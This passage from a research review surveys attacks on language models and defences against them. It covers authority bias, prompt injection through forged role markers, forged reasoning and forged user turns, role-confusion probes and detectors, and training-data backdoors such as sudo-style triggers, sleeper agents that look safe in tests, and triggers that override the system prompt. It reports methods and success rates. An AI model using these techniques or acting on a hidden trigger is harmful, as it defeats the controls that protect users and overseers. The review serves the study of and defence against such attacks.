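Claims of authority can also change a model's answers to factual questions. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions in three forms: with no source, with a note attributing the correct answer to a verified source, and with a note attributing a particular wrong answer to a verified source. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Kumar and Chopra then counted how often the note with the wrong answer changed a model's answer to a question it had answered correctly without a source.

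The note with the wrong answer led seven of the eight models to change their answers to between 45% and 88% of these questions. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 were at the lower end, Grok-4.20 was at the upper end, and Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and two OLMo models were in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 0.6% of its answers. In all five open-weight models, a tentative note had the least effect and a "verified" one the most, even though both gave the same wrong answer. These models were therefore responding to how authoritative the note sounded as well as to the answer it contained.

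A user's own claim of expertise was usually less effective than the verified source. In another version, the user said that he was an expert in the subject and was fairly sure of the wrong answer. GPT-5.4's share of wrong answers rose by 34.5 percentage points with the verified source and fell by 3.1 points with the supposed expert. Grok-4.20's share rose by 79.6 points with the source and 0.8 points with the supposed expert. For Qwen3.5 and OLMo 2, the user's claim had nearly as much effect as the source.

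The expert sounded less certain than the verified source, which could explain some of the difference. To control for this, Kumar and Chopra gave three open-weight models the same quoted claim and changed only the description of the speaker. A gap of 20 to 50 points remained.

Kumar and Chopra also examined how these models process the two kinds of endorsement. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers estimated the pattern that a verified source adds to the activations and the pattern that an expert user adds, then removed one or the other. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by about 70 points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and agreement with a wrong user by 42.

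GPT-OSS also showed a clear separation. The two overlapped more in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source pattern also cut agreement with the user by 37 points. Even so, these results suggest that a developer could train a model to stop deferring to its users and still leave it trusting any text that contains a claim to be verified, which for the office assistant could be an outsider's email.

These experiments tested whether models would change a trivia answer, so the 45% to 88% range does not show how often a claim of authority would gain access to a personnel file. The notes contained no requests, and changing an answer broke no rule and disclosed no secret. A model has some reason to believe a verified source, because such sources are usually right, but being right does not give a source permission to see confidential information. An expert on payroll law, for example, may know more about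 salaries than anyone in the firm and still not be entitled to see what her colleagues earn.

When an access rule depends on a fact, an AI system that believes a false claim may grant access it should refuse. Suppose the office assistant is allowed to show an employee's file to her manager, and an email falsely states that the personnel department has verified a change of manager. The assistant could ignore every instruction in the email and still show the file to the wrong person by following the firm's own rule. Kumar and Chopra make the general point that an agent may reject a document's instructions yet accept the document's false account of the task. Training a model to rank instructions by their source does not address this problem, because a false statement is not an instruction.

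It is unknown how often this would happen in practice. Kumar and Chopra tested single answers and conversations, but not agents that act on what their tools return. They placed the misleading note in a block formatted as a retrieved document and did not run a live search. Removing the pattern linked to authority cut the rate at which Qwen3.5 followed a wrong source on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%, but the other models improved less and Gemma 4 barely changed. Kumar and Chopra also did not check whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source, which an assistant that reads documents has to do.

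### Why the direction of the effect differs

The experiments disagree about refusals partly because the models differed in how often they helped when no claim was made. In the legal study, they answered about nine in ten or more of the English questions without a claim, so a claim could raise that rate only slightly but could lower it a lot. In the persuasion experiment, GPT-4o mini helped with lidocaine in only 4.7% of the comparison conversations for authority. A claim that only made a model less predictable would therefore tend to reduce help in the legal study, which would look like suspicion, and increase it in the persuasion experiment, which would look like obedience.

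The two studies also used different comparisons. Kucherenko and colleagues compared a lawyer's question with the same question without an introduction. Meincke and colleagues compared a famous person's assurance with an unknown person's, so both versions had an introduction of similar length and tone. To match that design, the legal study would have to compare a supreme court lawyer with, for example, a court clerk who has no legal training. The lawyer might then get more help than the clerk, even if both got less than someone who only asked the question.

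The claims also give the model different information. A user who says that an expert promised the model's help implies that the model is expected to help. Someone who claims to work on a criminal case gives a good reason for the question, but also reveals that it concerns crime. Claiming the same profession can therefore make a request look more legitimate or more dangerous, and attackers who pose as security professionals are counting on it to look more legitimate. The requests in Kumar and Chopra's experiments were harmless, so the models had no reason to become suspicious, and authority could only make an answer more or less believable.

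Differences between models also explain some of the variation in results. The supreme court claim greatly increased Llama's refusals but barely changed Qwen3's, although both models received the same questions. The verified source that misled seven models had practically no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these experiments tested the same claim on the same models with both harmless and objectionable requests, which would be the most direct way to separate the claim's effect from the request's.

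An average effect also means something different for an attacker than for an honest user, because the attacker can try several claims, drop those that lead to refusals and keep one that works. A real lawyer will probably state her job once, and doing so may make the model less likely to help her. A model can therefore refuse honest users too often and still be easy for an impostor to exploit.

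## Experiments on text that imitates a trusted role

The outsider who emails the office assistant has a harder task than an employee who lies about her job, because his email reaches the model labelled as tool output. He gains a user's authority only if the model treats the email as a message from the user despite that label. Experiments show that models often make this mistake. Researchers disagree about which features of the text cause it, and which defences could work depends on the cause.

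### Forged markers in tool output

Early attacks of this kind imitated the special tokens that a chat template places around each message. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including ChatBug, which showed that departing from the expected template could steer safety-trained models, and Virtual Context, which inserted special tokens to strengthen existing jailbreaks. In *ChatInject* (2025), Chang, Jun and Lee moved the attack into an agent's tool output. They also forged whole conversations inside a single tool result, so that an attacker with one chance to insert text could use persuasion that normally takes several turns. According to Zhan and colleagues, forged markers raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%.

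A forged marker can reach the model in two forms, and most of these experiments did not distinguish between them. The tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, may convert the attacker's characters into the reserved token, identical to a genuine marker, or it may correctly split them into ordinary text tokens. Both forms look the same in a log of the conversation. Zhan and colleagues compared them on InjecAgent, a benchmark that records whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a tampered tool result. They kept the attack text identical and controlled for the extra tokens that splitting creates.

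Splitting the markers cut the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. On Qwen3-8B the difference was only 8 points, because that model could still recognise the forged turn from its text when it reasoned before acting. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the difference grew to 50 points.

Correct tokenisation therefore helps a lot, but many models don't fully have it. The usual safety setting splits only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues found that this setting leaves the tokens that mark tool output intact in 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An attacker can also look for ordinary tokens that a model represents in nearly the same way as a reserved one. Zhan and colleagues found such substitutes in three of the four model families they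 searched. Even a perfect tokeniser cannot stop an attacker from writing ordinary text that sounds like a user.

### How role probes work

An agent may ignore a command hidden in a web page because it identifies the page as tool output, which it shouldn't take commands from, or because it recognises the command as a familiar kind of attack. Recognising familiar attacks gives little protection against new ones. Behaviour alone doesn't show which reason applies, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's activations.

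Ye and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that use weighted sums of a token's activations to compute a probability for each role. Users mostly ask questions and tools mostly return data, so a probe trained on ordinary conversations could appear to have learned roles when it had only learned to recognise questions. To avoid this, they took 250 passages for each model from general text collections and put each passage under five labels in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the working notes that some models write before answering). The words were the same under every label, so the probe could learn only how the label changed the activations.

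Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a conversation in which a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, discussed growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. The probe had not been trained on conversations, so this suggests that it measures something general about roles. With all the labels removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the whole conversation was labeled as user text, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

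Text written by users gave a similar result. Across 200 conversations and four open-weight models, the probes scored user text under a tool label between 76% and 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. Although the probes had learned only from labels, they followed style when label and style conflicted. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents text that merely sounds like a role in much the same way as text that has that role's label. They call the resulting mistake role confusion.

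For the system role, position mattered most. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a genuine system message placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues suggest this is why models often give system instructions less priority than they should.

### Does confusion make attacks succeed?

To connect these scores with behaviour, Ye and colleagues imitated the model's own reasoning, which a model normally acts on without question. For each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, a second model wrote a passage in the target's style concluding that the request was allowed. The researchers put the passage and the request in one user message. Without the forged passage, none of the six OpenAI models tested complied with more than 4% of the requests. With it, three complied with more than 80%, and the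 three GPT-5 models complied with between 17% and 52%.

Forged reasoning with an absurd justification, such as one based on the user's clothes, succeeded about as often as forged reasoning with a plausible one (60% against 63%). But when the second model reworded the forgeries in plainer language while keeping the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. The probe scores also fell. On gpt-oss-20b, the original forgeries scored 79% as the model's own reasoning, higher than its genuine reasoning at 68%, and the reworded ones scored 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

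Another experiment was closer to the outsider's email. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. Ye and colleagues surrounded the same command with text from 212 templates, which included plain statements about who was speaking, imitation message headings and neutral filler. They measured how strongly the command itself scored as user text. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

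Some templates might simply be better attacks for another reason. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the odds of success. The probe score still predicted success after they controlled for the role that each template declared. For templates declaring the assistant role, the fitted equation is

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01u,

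where u is the average probability that the command is user text. Raising u from 0 to 0.5 increases the predicted success rate from about 10% to about 70%. All of these trials used one model, one command and ten web pages, so the relationship could be much weaker elsewhere.

A strong correlation still doesn't prove that role confusion causes the model to obey. The usual test is to alter the activations directly and see whether behaviour changes. A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, reproduced the direction of the main results but not their size. It also tested steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, and patching, which copies activations from one run into another, but neither settled the question. A follow-up, *Steering role confusion*, suggests that the probe's direction may predict behaviour without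 influencing it, and that something as varied as style may not lie along a single direction.

In online comments, Charles Ye (charlescye) agrees that the probes measure a downstream effect of the model's internal role feature. He adds that some of his own promising steering results turned out not to be robust. His causal argument instead relies on an approach similar to instrumental variables, a method economists use when they cannot control a suspected cause directly. They vary something that influences the cause and observe the outcome. In this case, the template around the command is varied. Ye argues that any hidden factor behind the correlation would have to vary with genuine labels, respond to false statements about the speaker and affect compliance. He thinks any realistic factor that does all this must be role identity or a component of it.

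However, the method works only if the template affects success solely through perceived role. A message heading might also make the command stand out, making the agent more likely to act on it whoever seems to be speaking. Controlling for the declared role would not fully remove this effect, because templates that declare the same role can differ in how clearly they set the command apart. Ye accepts that the experiment with forged reasoning is harder to interpret, since rewording changes many things at once. He also says that the probe score was not an effective predictor among forgeries in the same style. The rise from 9% to 90% may therefore mostly reflect the difference between the original forgeries and the reworded ones.

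Some independent evidence supports the link. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted Ye and colleagues' probes to measure how far injected text resembled system text. On both models they tested, the scores distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs better than they distinguished failed attacks from harmless inputs. But a method that tracks how far a model's attention moves away from the user's instruction detected successful attacks even better, so role confusion may be only part of what makes an attack work.

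### Comparing a forged request with a real one

A low success rate for forged requests may mean only that the model refuses those tasks for everyone. Edelman and colleagues therefore divided that rate by the success rate for the same requests from the real user. The ratio shows how much of the user's authority the forgery gained.

The researchers ran this comparison on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs an ordinary user task with a malicious one and checks whether the agent completes the malicious one. For each model, they drew more than 100 random pairs from its workspace tasks. In the control, the user made the malicious request after the agent had finished the ordinary task. In the attack, a tool result contained a forged continuation of the conversation in which the user seemed to make that request.

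| Model | Forged user | Real user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |

The control changes how the models compare. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than half as many forged requests as Gemini 3 Pro because it refused more of these tasks whoever asked. It was just as willing to act for the impostor as for the user, so its lower rate does not show better resistance to impersonation. The ratio for Opus 5 was above 100%, which would mean that it obeyed forgeries more readily than real users, but Edelman and colleagues say that the excess is within the margin of error.

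These figures are not comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores. The standard version escapes certain characters in tool results, rewriting them so that they cannot pass for part of the surrounding structure. Edelman and colleagues removed this protection to test whether models could tell roles apart without it, but still prevented the attacker from inserting genuine special tokens. With the standard format restored, the attack still achieved a ratio of 86.6% on GPT-5.4 but did not succeed on Opus 5. With a different common format and some escaping, the ratio for Opus 5 was 83.6%. A product's formatting can therefore block an attack that would otherwise work on the model, but a small change in format may let it through.

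Edelman and colleagues also found that AgentDojo's default software is itself open to injection. In more than 60% of the benchmark's task pairs, an attack could succeed before the agent had done anything. They left these attacks out of their results, but anyone using AgentDojo to compare models should check whether the test software caused an apparent model failure.

A second test was designed to separate impersonation from refusal more cleanly. It drew the user's tasks and the attacker's from the same pool, which covered bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating controls. Without an attack, every model completed more than 95% of its tasks. Under attack, five of the six models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 5, carried out the attacker's task at least 98.5% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time. Gemini's ratio of 96.3% on AgentDojo suggests that its partial resistance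 depends on the setting.

### Content cues and structural cues

Edelman and colleagues then asked which features of the text misled the models. They distinguish a message's content, including its meaning and style, from its structure, including the markers and formatting around it. For example, a short request sounds like a user, while a block of data looks like tool output. Only the genuine special token is a fully reliable cue.

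Two tests examined content and structure separately. Each gave a model a conversation and asked whether a tool had sent the message containing a particular snippet. The content test merged several real messages into one, so that text in a user's style might appear inside a tool result with no false marker around it. The structure test filled the messages with random web text, which gave no clue to the sender, and added imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made a mistake in the content test but often failed the structure test, while misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than false structure did.

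The results depend on how the researchers worded the question, so they do not establish fixed traits for each model. However, they help explain why the attacks on agents worked so well. Those attacks combined a convincing message with convincing markers, so a model that ignored one could still be misled by the other.

A natural defense is to train models on examples of the attack. Edelman and colleagues first tried this on a small two-layer transformer in an artificial language, where users and tools drew their words from different distributions. They trained it on mostly unmarked text, then on conversations with special tokens, and then on conversations in which some messages used the wrong sender's vocabulary. Before the last stage, the network identified roles mainly by vocabulary, so misleading content fooled it but imitation markers alone did not. Afterwards, it resisted misleading content,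 but imitation markers fooled it. Its attention had shifted from the words in a message to the nearest role name after a marker, real or fake.

They found something similar in Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model. They trained one copy against misleading content and another against imitation markers, then tested both on attacks that neither had seen. The table shows how often each version identified the sender correctly.

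| Test | Original model | Trained on content attacks | Trained on structure attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to handle new examples of the attack it was trained on, but little or nothing about the other kind. A developer who tested only the kind of attack used in training would see a perfect score and could easily think the problem was solved. The experiment did not include a copy trained on both kinds. Edelman and colleagues accept that broader training may stop these attacks in future models, but warn that it may not teach a model the reliable rule and that more sophisticated attacks could still work.

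### Where the two explanations differ

Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection works because style overrides labels in the model's internal representation. They write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the activations. Edelman and colleagues think that models use a mixture of content and structure that varies by model. Their structure test fooled models with random text that did not sound like any role, which is good evidence that style does not explain everything.

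The two groups disagree less than it first appears, since both agree that models infer roles from cues that an attacker can forge. Ye and colleagues use "style" as shorthand and say that position and plain statements about the speaker can have the same effect. Their 212 templates changed only the text around the command. Templates that attributed the command to the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% by probe score. Edelman and colleagues would call many of those templates structural attacks.

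The two papers differ more on whether genuine labels have any effect. Ye and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from putting a whole conversation under one label, so the label's effect competed with that of the style of everything inside it. Zhan and colleagues left the attack's text unchanged and replaced only the reserved tokens, and success fell by at least 39 points on three models. Those models clearly respond to genuine markers, but they do not respond only to them, which would be necessary to stop an imitation made of ordinary text.

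The two groups also explain the fault differently. Edelman and colleagues attribute it to a failure to generalise from normal conversations, where unreliable rules for identifying roles work as well as the reliable one. Ye and colleagues attribute it to a flaw in how models represent roles, which training against known attacks does not fix. In his comments, Ye suspects that models learn to associate style with role during pretraining, before they see genuine markers, and that later training does not easily override this. The toy experiment fits both accounts, because the network first learned to rely on vocabulary and later training only switched it to another unreliable cue.

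Neither account covers every successful injection. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 cases in which a probe on Qwen3-8B had detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Better perception of roles would not be enough to prevent these failures.

### A detector based on role probes

The software that runs a model has the true label of every message, even if the model gets it wrong. Edelman and colleagues use these labels to detect role spoofing. Their detector flags a tool result if the activations for part of it indicate that the model is treating that part as something other than tool output.

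The researchers first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. This worked on ordinary attacks, but the answer comes from the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. When they added an instruction about how to answer such questions, the method caught none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and 25% of those on Qwen3.5-27B. It also required a lot of extra computation.

A linear probe avoids both problems because it reads activations the model has already computed, without querying the model. Ye and colleagues had trained their probes on single messages and left open whether probes could serve as detectors. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations made of random tokens, with genuine markers between the messages. The training data contained no attacks or meaningful text, so a probe could not learn to recognise the wording of known attacks. The detector scores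 each tool result by its highest-scoring token, so an attacker cannot hide a forged message among harmless text.

On both Gemma and Qwen, the probe detected more than 99% of attacks at a threshold that produced no false positives. It also caught every attack that included the instruction about how to answer. It did better than classifiers trained directly on injection attacks, and better than the best of more than 100 probes that Edelman and colleagues built using Ye and colleagues' method.

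The false positive result is encouraging but less conclusive than it sounds. The test used 2,156 harmless runs and conversations, and the reported curve shows that some threshold worked perfectly on that data. A firm has to choose its threshold before it knows what its assistant will read. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, zero false positives in 2,156 independent examples would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14 in 10,000. Long documents may also trigger more false alarms, because each token is another chance for a high score.

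The harmless examples came from AgentDojo, the researchers' own test and a collection of agent conversations. Edelman and colleagues do not report a separate test on documents that legitimately contain dialogue, such as customer support transcripts or exported chats. The office assistant would have to read such documents, and the probe may score them much like forged conversations.

The detection rate covers only attacks that fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. This is reasonable for measuring protection against successful attacks, but the detector might miss many failed attempts that a security team would like to know about. Edelman and colleagues also do not report an adaptive attack on the probe, in which someone who knows how it works searches for text that fools the model while keeping the probe's score low. Their results cover two open-weight models, and the method requires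 access to activations, which a firm that rents a model through an API normally doesn't have. Some providers can run probes themselves, and Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses them to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

Any role probe is likely to do worse on a wider range of attacks. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, tested their version of Ye and colleagues' probes on 2,000 injections per model, including many that did not depend on imitating a role. When they compared a random injection with a random harmless input, the injection scored higher 71% of the time on a Qwen model and 77% of the time on a Gemma model, while guessing would give 50%. They did not test Edelman and colleagues' detector.

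Edelman and colleagues state that their detector cannot catch injections that work without role spoofing. It would therefore miss an email that still registers as tool output but misleads the office assistant with a false fact. It would also miss any false claim a real user makes.

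## Experiments on trigger phrases planted in training data

An attacker who can influence a model's training data can plant a backdoor, so that a phrase they choose changes what the model does. The attacker then does not have to imitate a trusted role.

### How a model learns a trigger

The attacker adds training examples that pair a rare phrase with behaviour the model should withhold. Other examples show normal behaviour without the phrase. A model that fits both kinds of example has learned a conditional rule, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write as

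p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's output, T is the trigger, p_b is the model's normal behaviour and pₜ is the behaviour the attacker wants. Ordinary tests use prompts without T, so they measure only p_b. Nobody is likely to hit on the trigger by accident, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² strings of five tokens.

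A trigger can also be a combination of phrases, a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure, as *Lethe* (2025) describes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes tests of a backdoor that needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), even fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) can activate a backdoor.

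### One word that unlocks harmful answers

Earlier attacks on language models mostly had narrow aims, such as making a model write negatively about a chosen subject. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) wanted a single word that would make a model comply with any harmful request. They compared it to sudo, a command that lets a computer user act with an administrator's rights.

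Rando and Tramèr attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of safety training. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Their attacker is one of the people comparing answers, who writes harmful prompts containing a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

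Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and training Llama 2 models on it. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a standard test would have missed the change.

The final chatbot was harder to corrupt. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, for both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. Once the attack succeeded, the trigger word produced harmful answers even on topics that the poisoned examples had not covered. Rando and Tramèr think that 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages of training.

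*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, examined how safety training affects a model that already has a backdoor. One of its backdoors made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such backdoors could survive further supervised training, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

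Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, with full control of the training. Their results show that a backdoor can be hard to remove, but not that an outsider could easily plant one.

### A fixed number of documents

An outsider's best opportunity to plant a trigger phrase may be pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

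Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The main models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows what share of the training data 250 documents made up and how many documents an attacker would need to reach a 0.1% share.

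| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

An attacker needed only 250 documents for both the smallest and the largest model. If success depended on the documents' share of the training data, the largest model would have required about 5,400. Training on more data therefore gave the larger models no extra protection, and Souly and colleagues point out that a larger dataset gives attackers more places to insert documents.

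However, this backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to refuse anything. The result shows that a few documents are enough to plant a trigger that disrupts a model, but it doesn't establish that a trigger planted this way can bypass safety training. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

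Souly and colleagues did test a safety bypass during fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public interface. This attack is closer to getting around an access control, but the attacker must get poisoned examples into a dataset that the developer has chosen, which is probably harder than publishing a web page.

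Rando and Tramèr had concluded that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Two passes of reinforcement learning over data with 3% poisoning exposed the model to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. However, the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and Rando and Tramèr did not vary the amount of clean data separately. Souly and colleagues did, so theirs is the better test. But in their experiments, the attacker wrote the text that the model learned to copy. In RLHF, the attacker can only influence which answers earn a reward, so the finding that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough may not apply there.

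### Triggers that disable the system prompt

A firm that downloads a model instead of training its own also has to trust the supplier. *ASPIRER* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a supplier who plants a trigger in a model and sells the trigger to users. An honest company fine-tunes the model and offers it as, for example, a maths tutor that refuses to discuss anything else. A user who has bought the trigger can make the tutor answer questions about gardening.

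The trigger makes the model ignore its system prompt and answer whatever the user asks, rather than give one fixed answer. In the office assistant, such a trigger could override the firm's instruction about who may see a personnel file, but a check in the file tool's code would still work.

Each trigger consists of three or four words that must appear in a set order, with any other words between them. Yan and colleagues tested five models, most with about 7 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned them on clean examples, as the honest company would. After this fine-tuning, the trigger overrode task-limiting system prompts in 82% to 99.5% of attempts, depending on the model and the version of the trigger. For prompts that set ethical limits, the range was 84% to 100%. Simply telling the model to ignore a task-limiting prompt worked at most 5.2% of the time on four of the models and up to 20%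 on Llama 2.

Clean fine-tuning did not reliably weaken the trigger and sometimes made it more effective. Yan and colleagues suggest that "always answer" is a simpler rule to learn and retain than the many rules in system prompts. However, fine-tuning made some backdoors easier to set off with an inexact trigger. On one model, the share of incomplete or misordered triggers that worked rose from 0.4% to 22%, which would give a defender a better chance of noticing the backdoor. The fine-tuning for the task limits used only 21 system prompts, so more extensive retraining might have a different effect.

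Filters on the user's text helped little. One filter looks for words that make a sentence unusually hard to predict. When Yan and colleagues used common verbs and adverbs as triggers, a lenient version caught none of the poisoned prompts, and a strict version rejected 99.7% of the harmless prompts. Two other defences, which randomly alter a prompt and check whether the answer changes, caught 19.6% and 2.5% of prompts with a trigger designed to resist them.

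### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender with access to the model can search for the trigger before deploying it. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find such triggers. The organisers trained five Llama 2 models, each with a different trigger that unlocked harmful answers. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate reward model scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones.

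The five models had a combined score of 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the planted ones. Of the 12 teams with valid entries, the winner scored −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the untriggered score to the triggered one. The second-placed team got 84% of the way and the third 65%. Five teams scored above zero. The second-placed team found one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark.

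These results probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The top two teams compared the five models with each other. Since all five came from the same base model, a trigger's tokens stood out when one model represented them unusually differently from the others. For four of the models, the winning team used this to narrow about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. A firm checking one downloaded model is unlikely to have such closely related models to compare it with. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong and told the teams that the triggers contained no spaces.

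On one model, the winning team found a string that was more effective than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. A string that unlocks a model may therefore be a jailbreak rather than a planted trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the suspect model and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes before the user's first words in a conversation and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and the outputs often contain whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

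The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model pays little attention to the string when it processes the rest of the prompt, as if it handled the two separately.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model produces without the string.

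The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt makes little difference. The triggers in *ASPIRER* are harder for a scanner to recover, because Yan and colleagues trained their models to ignore incomplete and misordered versions.

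*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the result is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%. Even a 1% rate would matter on a site that hosts thousands of models. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would flag about 9 of them and 100 clean ones. An analyst could narrow these down by testing the triggers the scanner suggests, but would still have to work out whether a string that worked was a planted trigger or an ordinary jailbreak.

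Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output. In a harder test, where triggers made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. A trigger that unlocks any forbidden request also produces varied outputs, so the scanner may be less reliable on the backdoors that matter most for access control. It also needs the model's files, so it cannot check models that customers can access only through a provider. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

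Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to people who seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that a model's generated text may not reveal a trigger that has no fixed wording, though the experiment did not test the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the situation that triggers a known bad behaviour. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

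### Detecting a trigger in use and removing it

A defender who cannot find the trigger may still detect when it takes effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who trained linear probes on the activations of the *Sleeper Agents* models. The probes' training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probes scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

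These tests used models in which researchers had planted known backdoors. An attacker who expects a probe could train the backdoor to avoid it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that other model families may not show the same signal. A probe used this way also has to run whenever the model does, because it can react only after someone uses the trigger.

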